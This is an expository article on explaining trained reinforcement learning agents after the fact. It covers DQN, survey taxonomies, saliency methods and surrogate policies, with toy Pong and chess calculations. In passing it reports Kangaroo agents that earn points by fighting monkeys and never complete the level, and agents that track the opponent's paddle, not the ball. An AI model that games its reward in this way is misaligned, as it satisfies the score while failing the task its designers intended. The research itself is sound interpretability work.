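# Post-hoc explainability of reinforcement learning agents: the kinds of method, the focus on visual inputs, and what the explanations can establish

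## What is there to explain about a trained reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have trained agents to play backgammon, Go and video games, and engineers hope to use them for driving and for running power grids. Most strong agents make their decisions with a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can follow such a function by reading it, so people call these agents black boxes. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make agents understandable. Some build agents that people can read from the start. Others work on post-hoc explanation, which means explaining agents that are already trained and were not designed to be readable.

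### The learning loop

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. In the video game Pong, two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent playing Pong receives a reward of +1 when its opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 on every other step.

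What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The designer chooses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 20 steps from now adds 0.82 to the return, and a point earned 100 steps from now adds 0.37.

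A policy is the rule by which an agent turns its current input into an action. Some policies always pick the same action in the same state, while others give each action a probability and draw one. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a state and follows its policy afterwards. If "up" has a Q-value of 0.6 and "down" has 0.2, the agent estimates that going up would earn 0.4 of a point more on average in the long run.

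The classic way to learn Q-values keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step the method shifts the entry for the action just taken towards a better-informed estimate. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the entry for "up" stands at 0.50, the step brought no reward, and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 0.80. With γ = 0.99 the new estimate is 0.792, and with α = 0.1 the entry moves to about 0.529. Over many games, credit for a won point spreads backwards in this way to the moves that led up to it.

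### From a table to a network

A table is enough for noughts and crosses but impractical for a video game. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has only 128 bytes of working memory, but these can take 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, a number with 309 digits. Much of the research uses games for this console, which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned into a test bed. The software runs the original games and gives them all the same interface. The input is the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, the agent responds with one of 18 joystick actions, and the reward is normally the change in the score. People other than the researchers designed the games, and designed them to differ from one another, so a method that learns many of them is less likely to owe its success to tuning for one task.

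Atari games became a standard test, and this also shaped research on explaining agents. Researchers still use the games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) covered 26 of them, and *Memento 3* (2026) used Pong to compare reinforcement learning with a system that writes and revises a rulebook for the game.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes the last four screens as input, because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. Each screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network outputs one Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest value, apart from occasional random moves. Training uses the same kind of target as the table method, but adjusts the network's numbers,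 called weights, to move its output towards the target. All states share these weights, so, unlike in a table, learning from one screen also affects the output for similar screens.

DQN learned seven games with the same design and settings. On Pong, it won by 20 points on average, while an expert human player lost by 3 and random play lost by about 20. On the submarine game Seaquest, it scored 1,705 and the human scored 28,010. A later version, published in 2015, did better than humans on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

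DQN is a convolutional network, a kind of network made for images. Each filter in its first layer is a small grid of weights that covers 8 by 8 pixels in each of the four frames. The network slides the filter over the picture four pixels at a time, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. A high sum means that part of the picture resembles the filter's pattern, so one pass produces a 20 by 20 map of where the pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter detects a ball near the top of the screen just as it does near the bottom, a property that the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls shift-invariance. The first layer has 16 filters. A second layer applies 32 filters to the resulting maps, and fully connected layers turn its output into Q-values.

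For a game with six actions, this adds up to about 680,000 weights. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives code for a larger network with about 1.7 million. Anyone with the file can look at every weight, but can learn almost nothing from a single one. The agent is a black box in the sense that its workings, though fully visible, are too complex to follow.

Actor-critic methods train the policy directly. One part of the network, the actor, gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, estimates the value of the state. Training makes an action more likely in a state if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) ran many copies of such an agent in parallel. The resulting method, A3C, beat the best earlier Atari results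 in half the training time.

The actor's last layer gives one number for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same policy. Q-values, by contrast, are in units of reward, so one can compare them with the points the agent goes on to win. An explanation of an agent usually explains one of these numbers, and a reader needs to know which.

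### What people ask of a finished agent

After training, the weights no longer change, so the same four frames always produce the same Q-values or action probabilities. Anyone with access to the network can run it on real or altered screens as often as they like. The reward shaped the weights during training, but the finished agent does not use it to choose actions.

We can learn some facts about an agent without a special method. Mnih and colleagues plotted the value that DQN predicted during part of a game of Seaquest. The prediction jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The curve is good evidence that the network had learned to anticipate points. It doesn't show which part of the screen the prediction depended on, or what the agent would have done if it had no torpedo to fire at an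 enemy.

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they aim to explain: a single action, a sequence of actions, or the policy as a whole. A driver whose navigation system suddenly sends them down an odd road would ask about a single action. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), who use this example in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reason may be harmless, such as a traffic jam ahead, but a driver who isn't told the reason has little cause to trust the advice.

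Someone deciding whether to use an agent will care more about its general strategy. A good score is not enough to decide on, because the agent may have earned it without doing the intended task. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and free her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight monkeys. These agents scored fairly high but never completed the level.

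People also want to know where an agent will fail in situations it has not yet met. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents on their own version of Pong against a simple program that always followed the ball. They judged these agents unsuitable for a demonstration against human players. The agents seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, and a human's paddle is a much poorer sign.

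### Why an image classifier is easier

Some methods for explaining agents began as ways to explain classifiers, networks that label pictures. A classifier's task ends once it has labelled the picture. Someone who asks why it answered "cat" can at least check whether the explanation points to the cat.

The consequences of an agent's action can come late. Mnih and colleagues put the delay between an action and its reward at up to thousands of steps. In Pong, the agent may lose a point because of a move it made while the ball was still on the far side of the screen. An account of the last move before the miss would then explain very little. A full explanation of why the agent moved up would have to include what its network predicts will follow from moving up and from the other actions.

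The agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions. An agent that moves left will see more of the left, whereas a classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next. Mnih and colleagues observed that small changes to a policy's weights could greatly change which states it visits. An agent may therefore look competent because it rarely enters the situations it handles badly, and explanations drawn from its usual games will not cover those situations.

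The agent's goal also needs explaining. A classifier's training pictures come with the right answers, but nobody tells an agent the right move in any given state. It gets a stream of rewards, most of them zero in a game like Pong, and these are its only information about what the designer intended. An observer who knows that the aim of the Atari game Kangaroo is to rescue a joey can easily read that purpose into moves that have nothing to do with it. For this sort of reason, Qing and colleagues argue that categories made for explaining predictions suit reinforcement learning badly, and they instead sort methods by the parts of the learning problem, such as reward.

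One advantage of studying game-playing agents is that the Atari software can save the exact state of a game and restore it later. A researcher can then return to the same moment, force a different action, and see what happens. Researchers who study image classifiers can rarely rerun the events that produced an image.

### The paddle example

Pong's built-in opponent moves its paddle to the height of the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation above 99% between the two heights. An agent can therefore learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Two toy agents illustrate this with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

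An agent receives three numbers: the heights of the ball (b), its own paddle (p) and the opponent's paddle (o). Heights run from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top, and each of the three averages 0.5 over training. In training the opponent follows the ball perfectly, so o equals b at every step.

- Agent A computes the score b − p.
- Agent B computes the score o − p.

Each agent moves its paddle up if its score is positive and down if its score is negative.

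When the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at 0.8 and the agent's own paddle is at 0.5, agents A and B both have a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and both move up. In every training scene o equals b, so the two scores are equal, and no record of the training games, however long, contains a move on which the agents differ.

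## How does explaining an agent after training differ from building a readable one?

The formulas of the two paddle agents are short enough that anyone can read them and see that agent A follows the ball and agent B follows the opponent's paddle. An agent whose policy people can read directly is intrinsically interpretable. If a large network computed each score instead, nobody could read off this difference. An observer would need a post-hoc method to find it, such as comparing the agents' moves on a screen where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

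CUSTARD, a method for building readable agents, produces a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. As Milani, Topin and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), CUSTARD adds new actions to the task, each of which adds a question to the tree. During training, neural networks learn which questions are useful, but the finished policy is the tree itself.

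*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) gives the example of a post-hoc method that blurs one small area of an Atari screen at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes. The method works on agents that have already learned to play, and it does not change their weights.

### What counts as readable

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton drew this distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay mainly about classifiers and similar models. He contrasts transparency, which concerns how a model works, with post-hoc interpretability, which covers whatever else people can learn from it. He describes three levels of transparency.

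A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Agent A's decision takes one subtraction. A single DQN decision takes about three million multiplications, and a person doing one per second would need 34 days without a break.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning of its own. A decision tree that splits on whether the ball is above the paddle meets this definition. The same kind of tree applied to DQN's input would not, because that input consists of 28,224 brightness values, and whether pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.4 has no meaning by itself.

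The last level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Size also affects how well a person can understand a policy. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endings (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a person can follow any one decision in a minute but could never survey the whole policy. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two forms, one that depends on the size of the model and one that depends on the computation needed for a single output. He also denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are inherently interpretable, since a very deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact network.

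Lipton asks less of post-hoc methods, which should provide useful information about a model even if its workings stay obscure. He includes verbal explanations, visualisations, explanations of single outputs and comparisons with similar cases. He notes that we understand other people in the same way, since we can't trace their reasons through their brains. Two of his examples come from reinforcement learning. One is a saliency map for a deep Q-network. In the other, one model plays a game while a second, trained on human players' explanations, describes the strategy in words. Lipton warns that these descriptions may sound plausible without faithfully reflecting the agent's decisions.

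He also calls the division "not absolute", because some methods used after training are meant to show what a model's parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adopted both the division and the three levels for machine learning in general. Heuillet and colleagues, who included Díaz-Rodríguez, took the division from that paper for their 2020 survey of reinforcement learning. They define post-hoc methods as those that rely on analysis after the algorithm "finishes its training and execution", and add that most of those they found were for agents with visual input. They describe such analysis as "enhancing" the algorithm from a black box to something somewhat explainable. The word is a little misleading, because the blurring method improves only the observer's knowledge and leaves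 the agent's weights and moves the same.

Researchers don't agree on how to use "interpretability" and "explainability". Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, note that many papers use them interchangeably. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanation, reserves "interpretability" for models that people can read and "explainability" for explanations added afterwards. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose using "interpretability" for both. Readers therefore have to check whether an agent described as interpretable is itself readable or was explained after training.

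### Why not always build a readable agent?

Puiutta and Veith describe the usual trade-off between readability and performance. Simple models yield accurate explanations but solve hard problems less well. Post-hoc methods leave the original model's performance intact, but it is harder to get simple and satisfying explanations from them. Puiutta and Veith suspect that researchers find it easier to simplify a complex model that already works than to make a simple one work.

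Heuillet and colleagues are more optimistic about performance. They report that transparent agents can mostly match the best results on the tasks they were designed for. But they caution that most of these designs serve one particular task and rely on knowledge about it, such as which kinds of reward it contains.

The input is a further obstacle to building a readable agent. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks, and that the processing can make the inputs hard to understand. An agent that plays from a screen has the same difficulty, since the designer must turn pixels into quantities such as the height of the ball before a short list of rules can use them.

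Building a readable agent is sometimes not an option. If an operator wants to know why the agent that runs a power grid cut off a line last night, building a readable replacement won't explain the decision, because a different agent might not have cut off the line.

### How surveys sort the methods

Puiutta and Veith sort methods by scope and time. Scope separates local explanations of one decision from global explanations of the whole policy. Time separates intrinsic from post-hoc methods. The scheme is easy to apply to a finished explanation, but they define post-hoc as making a second, simpler model of the trained one. That definition excludes saliency maps, one of their own examples, because these need no second model.

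Two surveys from the same year disagree about how common post-hoc methods are. Puiutta and Veith list three intrinsic methods and twelve post-hoc ones, and conclude that post-hoc methods are much more common. Heuillet and colleagues classify only three of 17 works as post-hoc. Much of the gap arises because the surveys cover different papers, but they also classify some of the same papers differently. Both cover reward decomposition, a causal model of a StarCraft II player, and a method that picks out interesting moments from an agent's history, but they agree only on the last, which both classify as post-hoc.

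In the StarCraft case, researchers drew a graph of how the quantities in the game affect one another (more barracks allow more soldiers, who destroy more buildings) and fitted equations to the links while the agent was training. They used the graph and equations to answer questions such as why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. Puiutta and Veith call the method post-hoc because people read a second model beside the agent. Heuillet and colleagues class it as a transparent algorithm because the equations were fitted during training. "Transparent" is a generous label, since the agent's own policy is no easier to read.

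Milani and colleagues abandon both axes and ask which part of the learning problem an explanation concerns. Their sample of 49 papers falls into these groups:

- Feature importance covers the parts of the current input that affect an action.
- Learning process covers past experience, the reward, and the agent's expectations about how its environment will respond.
- Policy level covers long-term behaviour.

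Unlike a classification by scope and time, the scheme shows that a method can explain every action correctly and still leave people ignorant of the agent's plan. Policy-level summaries reveal the plan by leaving out detail. Milani and colleagues also observe that explanations of the learning process generally need extra information or extra learning during training, so nobody can produce them for an agent that is already trained. However, the scheme puts a tree that is itself the agent, a tree that imitates a network and a saliency map all under feature importance, although only the first is an exact account of the agent.

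Qing and colleagues object that these groups overlap. A policy written as a short program shows which inputs led to a particular action and also describes long-term behaviour, so it could go in either group. They instead group methods under four headings, which are the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes four levels of explanation. Feature-level methods find the important parts of an input, state-level methods find the important steps in a game, dataset-level methods look for the training data that shaped the agent, and model-level methods deal with policies that can be understood directly. State-level methods are useful for agents whose mistakes show up late, since they can point to the step at which a game was lost. But the scheme doesn't separate explanations built into an agent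 from those produced after training. It groups decision trees that designers built from the start with rules extracted from a trained network, and attention modules inside an agent with saliency maps computed afterwards.

The most recent survey, by Saulières, sorts methods by what they explain and how, and treats the split between intrinsic and post-hoc as part of the "how". Among methods that produce a policy people can read, he counts 54 works that learn one directly and 34 that fit a surrogate policy, a readable imitation of a black-box agent. Saulières's counts are not comparable with Puiutta and Veith's finding, which they appear to reverse, because they leave out methods that produce no readable policy, such as saliency maps. Of the 54 works, 20 break a task into smaller ones, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. Saulières's scheme helps readers quickly find the papers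 relevant to a question. It is less helpful for surrogates, because it lists their target as "policy" although the policy people read is the copy.

### What a post-hoc method needs

Methods for explaining a finished agent also differ in the access they require. A company that rents an agent over the internet may be able to send it inputs and see its actions, but not its weights. The least demanding methods need only recorded play, meaning the inputs and actions of past games. Others need queries, in which the researcher chooses inputs and observes the outputs. Some use gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each input number changes, and these normally require the network itself. So do methods that use activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Others need a controllable simulator, which allows researchers to restore a scene and play on from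 it.

| Post-hoc method | What it explains | Access it needs | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution with gradients | One output for one input | Gradients | A score for each part of the input, often as a saliency map |
| Feature attribution with altered inputs | One output for one input | Queries | The same |
| Surrogate policy | The policy as a whole, by way of a copy | Recorded play or queries; some methods also use a simulator | A tree, program, list of rules or equation |
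| Example scenes from real games | Behaviour at important moments | Recorded play, often with Q-values; some methods need a simulator | Film clips or single screens |
| Invented scenes | What would change the action, or where the agent expects to do badly | Queries or gradients, and a model that can draw screens | An artificial screen |
| Written accounts | One action or a strategy | Recorded play, and for some methods explanations by people | Sentences |
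| Analysis of internal activity | What the network computes on the way to its output | Activations | Groups of similar states, or labels for parts of the network |

The kind of access a researcher chooses limits what they can find out about an agent. No method that uses only recorded play from training can distinguish agent A from agent B, but a single query can. With the ball at 0.8 and both paddles at 0.5, agent A has a score of 0.3 and moves up, while agent B has a score of 0 and no preference.

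Some state-level methods use a set of games collected in advance to fit a model that estimates how much each step contributed to the final reward. Cheng and colleagues point out that the results depend on the quality of the collected games, and that the model is of little use for states that never occurred in them. StateMask avoids this problem by interacting with the environment. It learns at which steps random actions can replace the agent's own with little effect on the final reward, and treats the remaining steps as critical. This requires a simulator, or a real environment in which random actions do no harm.

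Some kinds of access are also harder to get than they seem. One method that Puiutta and Veith describe for building a surrogate policy can learn from data saved during the agent's training. If no data was saved, the finished agent plays new games and the method learns from those. The two sources differ because early training includes many poor moves that the finished agent would no longer make.

### Borderline cases

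Researchers can settle most doubtful cases by asking whether they could apply the method to a finished agent without changing its weights. If so, the method is post-hoc. If not, it is part of building the agent, though that doesn't make the resulting agent readable.

**Reward decomposition.** An ordinary Q-value is a single number, and a person can't tell from it what the agent hopes to gain or avoid. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019 to split the reward into types with a meaning, and Heuillet and colleagues describe the method in some detail. In a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, the types might be landing, crashing and fuel. The network then learns one Q-value per type:

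R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + …

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent takes the action with the largest total Q-value. It can learn the Q-values for each reward type with the ordinary Q-learning rule, using the action a* that has the largest total in the next state s′. The target for type c is then r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a*). These targets add up to the ordinary target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), so the parts still sum to the usual Q-value.

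Suppose firing the engine has Q-values of 6.0 for landing, −1.0 for crashing and −1.2 for fuel, a total of 3.8. Doing nothing has 5.0, −3.0 and 0, a total of 2.0, so the agent fires the engine. A reward difference explanation subtracts the values for doing nothing from those for firing, which gives +1.0 for landing, +2.0 for crashing and −1.2 for fuel. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only as many of the advantages as it takes to outweigh the disadvantages. The lower risk of a crash is enough here, since its advantage of 2.0 outweighs the 1.2 lost on fuel.

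Such differences can expose a fault. In one example from the spacecraft game, they showed that shortly before a crash the agent preferred doing nothing to firing its main engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties such as the one for using fuel.

Puiutta and Veith classify reward decomposition as post-hoc, while Heuillet and colleagues classify it as a transparent algorithm. Heuillet and colleagues are right about the timing, because the designer has to split the reward before training begins, as Milani and colleagues stress, and the network needs a separate output for each reward type. The method can't be applied to an agent already trained on a single reward. But the network between the screen and the Q-values is as opaque as DQN's, so the method shows what the agent expects from each action, but not which parts of the screen led to that expectation.

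A researcher with a simulator can recover some of this for a trained agent by restoring a scene, forcing an action, letting the agent play on, and adding up each type of reward separately. Averages over many runs show which rewards the action tends to bring under the agent's policy. This post-hoc method would describe the results of the agent's behaviour, but it would not show that the network itself takes account of crashes and fuel separately.

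Some researchers build an attention module into the network to weight regions of the input, so that the agent produces its own saliency map as it plays. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, distinguish this built-in saliency from post-hoc saliency, which affects neither the model nor its training. They place the module between the convolutional layers and the fully connected ones. It computes a weight for each position on the grid that the convolutional layers produce, which strengthens or weakens the features there. To draw the map, they project each weight back onto the area of the screen that feeds that position.

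The name "free lunch" refers to performance. Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents for each design on six Atari games. The module increased the number of weights by about 9%. Average scores were higher than the standard network's in five games and slightly lower in the sixth, but the scores varied widely. In Space Invaders the average rose from 3,867 to 9,359, with a standard deviation of 13,230. These results support only the claim that the module did no clear harm. A second design gave sharper maps but lower scores. Nikulin and colleagues attribute the lower scores at least partly to a step that adds up the features over all positions, which may lose information such as where the ball is.

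The attention module's maps are not post-hoc, because adding the module to an existing agent means training again, and the maps then explain a new agent. Heuillet and colleagues likewise place agents with built-in attention among the transparent algorithms. The attention weights have an advantage over a map computed later because they are part of the calculation that leads to the action. But they show only how strongly the features at a position pass on to the next layer, not what those features represent or what the later layers do with them.

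Researchers usually fit a surrogate, a model that approximates a black-box agent, to explain the agent post hoc. Milani and colleagues warn that such an explanation describes the approximation and not the original policy. This warning no longer applies if the surrogate replaces the network and chooses the actions itself, because the surrogate is then the agent's policy.

Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, or PIRL, is a method of this kind. It trains a network first and then searches for a short program that behaves like it. Puiutta and Veith class PIRL as intrinsic, while Saulières lists it among the surrogates. Both labels are defensible, because Saulières goes by how the program was produced and Puiutta and Veith go by what the user ends up with. Puiutta and Veith report that in a car-racing simulator the network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly,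 coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it had not been trained on.

Once the program drives the car, it is an intrinsically interpretable agent, just as a CUSTARD tree is, although networks helped to grow the tree. The program's text describes exactly how the car now drives. But the text is still a post-hoc explanation of the network that the program imitated, and the program drives better on new tracks, a sign that the two differ.

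## How do saliency maps show what an agent responds to in an image?

Unlike a surrogate policy, a saliency map comes from the agent's own network. It explains one output, such as the Q-value of moving up, for one screen. The map is a heat map laid over that screen, brightest where the output depends most on the picture. Some methods calculate this dependence from the network's weights, while others alter part of the screen and record how much the output changes.

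### Gradient maps

The simplest measure is the gradient. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the Q-value of "up" by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 0.2. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe the method as an approximation. For screens very close to the current one, s₀, the Q-value is nearly a weighted sum of the pixels:

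Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Each weight in w is the gradient for one pixel, and the map shows how large the weights are. Network training software can compute all 28,224 gradients for a DQN input in a single backward pass. Researchers often call the map a Jacobian map, after the mathematical name for a table of gradients.

Agent A's score is b − p, so its gradient is +1 for the ball, −1 for its own paddle and 0 for the opponent's paddle. Agent B's score is o − p, so its gradient is 0 for the ball, −1 for its own paddle and +1 for the opponent's paddle. These gradients are the same in every scene, so they always distinguish the two agents.

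Gradient maps of deep networks are harder to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found them generally poor for Atari agents. They explain that a gradient can point towards physically meaningless changes, which produce a screen that no game would show. In Pong, for example, the ball moves as a block, and the game never makes just one of its pixels 1% brighter.

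A gradient also describes only how an output responds to very small changes in the current screen. Suppose the output rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and stays level beyond that. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is 0, although turning the pixel black would lower the output.

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, by Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, applies Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, to A3C agents. The method takes the gradient of the chosen action's logit with respect to every position in the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, normally the last. It averages these gradients over positions to give each filter a weight, then uses the weights to sum the filters' maps. Finally, it sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the screen.

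An agent trained to play Seaquest never learned to surface for air. In the frames before it ran out of oxygen, its Grad-CAM maps showed no strong response on the oxygen bar, which fits its behaviour. The maps for the space shooter BeamRider are harder to interpret, because they centred on the icons for the remaining torpedoes even when the agent chose an action that didn't fire one. Grad-CAM multiplies each filter's weight by its activity, so a region can light up because a filter responds strongly there, even if that region doesn't affect the choice.

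### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues preferred to make a larger change, by blurring one small area of the current frame at a time. The altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A ⊙ M(i, j)

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ means multiplying two images pixel by pixel. M(i, j) is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that is highest at the point (i, j) and falls off around it along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. The altered frame therefore shows the blurred copy near the chosen point and the original further away. If the ball is there, the blur makes its position less certain. Researchers working on classifiers had earlier covered parts of images with grey squares, but a square adds edges and a colour that a network may respond to.

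The score for each point compares the actor's logits z before and after the blur:

S = ½ · ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

A region's score in the actor's map is half the sum of the squared changes in the action logits. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 1 and 0.2, the score is ½ · (0.25 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.145. The critic's map uses half the squared change in the critic's estimate of the state's value. Greydanus and colleagues draw the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. The two can differ because a region may affect how many points the network predicts without affecting the next move.

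Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a region counted for or against an action. Summing over all actions also hides which action a region affected. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. However, a blur that raised all three logits by 1 would score 1.5, even though it left the action probabilities unchanged.

Greydanus and colleagues study agents that receive one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time. They compute a saliency score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which requires 256 altered copies of each frame, and then scale the map up to full size. A 2,000-frame video therefore takes about half a million runs of the network. Gradient methods take much less computation because they need only one backward pass per map.

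These agents also have an LSTM, a memory layer that carries information over from earlier frames, but the method blurs only the latest frame. A low score for the ball may therefore mean that the agent ignores the ball, or that its memory already holds enough to predict where the ball is.

### Which neutral value to use

Blurring is one of the methods that replace part of the input with a baseline, a value chosen to be neutral. The paddle agents illustrate the effect of the choice of baseline. In the scene where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at 0.8 and the agent's own paddle is at 0.5, the baseline for every input could be 0.5, the average in training.

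Agent A's score is 0.3. Replacing the ball's height with 0.5 lowers the score to 0, and half the squared change is ½ · 0.3² = 0.045. Replacing the opponent's paddle doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing the agent's own paddle, since it is already at 0.5.

| | Ball | Own paddle | Opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, gradient | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent A, replacement score | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
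| Agent B, gradient | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Agent B, replacement score | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

The replacement scores correctly separate the agents, but computing them requires putting the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights. A real network might behave erratically on such an input, which is unlike any it was trained on.

The zeros for the agents' own paddles are misleading, because both agents subtract p from another height in every decision, as the gradient of size 1 shows. If the paddle were at 0.2, its replacement score would be 0.045, the same as the ball's. If the ball were at 0.5 and agent A's own paddle at 0.3, the ball would score 0 and the paddle 0.02, and a reader could easily conclude that agent A ignores the ball.

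Changing the baseline also changes the scores. If we replace heights with 0 in the original scene, the ball scores 0.32 for agent A and the agent's own paddle scores 0.125. Neither baseline is the correct one, because the earlier one measures the effect of moving an object to the middle of the screen and this one measures the effect of moving it to the bottom. A score of 0 therefore shows only that replacing the input with the baseline leaves the output unchanged. Before claiming that an agent ignores an input, we should check scenes where the input is far from the baseline.

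Blurring has a similar limitation. An empty stretch of background looks the same after a blur, so it always scores 0, even if the agent moves there because it is empty.

### Masking whole objects

People think about games in terms of objects such as ghosts and balls, and a cloud of bright pixels can be hard to connect with these. Iyer and colleagues therefore score whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small sample picture of it over the screen, a technique called template matching. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and takes the difference

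w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the screen without the object. Unlike the blur score, w keeps its sign. A positive w means that the agent expects more reward with the object present, and a negative w means that it expects less. A screen has few objects, so a map takes few runs of the network. However, someone has to supply the sample pictures, and the map can only include objects on that list.

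Iyer and colleagues tested their saliency maps on 40 people who watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. The participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen, and were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw the maps were right in 58.0% of cases and those who saw ordinary screenshots in 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

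The maps did help in individual scenes. In one, the agent carried on down towards the pellets, as 60% of the people with maps predicted, while 75% of those with screenshots expected it to turn left for a cherry. The maps left out the maze walls and didn't show clearly what each object was, which probably made them less helpful. A fairer test would give people the maps and the screenshots together.

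### Explaining one action and not the whole position

A saliency map can highlight objects that don't explain the agent's move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which White traps a rook and a queen with a bishop. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move much worse, so methods that track the position's value or the Q-value of the chosen move mark the queen as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes another move more attractive but leaves the value of the bishop move unchanged. The blur score adds up changes over all actions, so it would highlight this pawn too.

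Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to give both pieces low scores. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, so that a change that affects all moves equally cancels out. Specificity, written Δp, is the fall in the chosen move's probability when a piece is removed. To measure relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and compares the probabilities of the remaining moves before and after the removal. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, a kind of average that is low when either of them is low:

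K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

In a made-up position that illustrates the formula, the agent has three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and it plays the first.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

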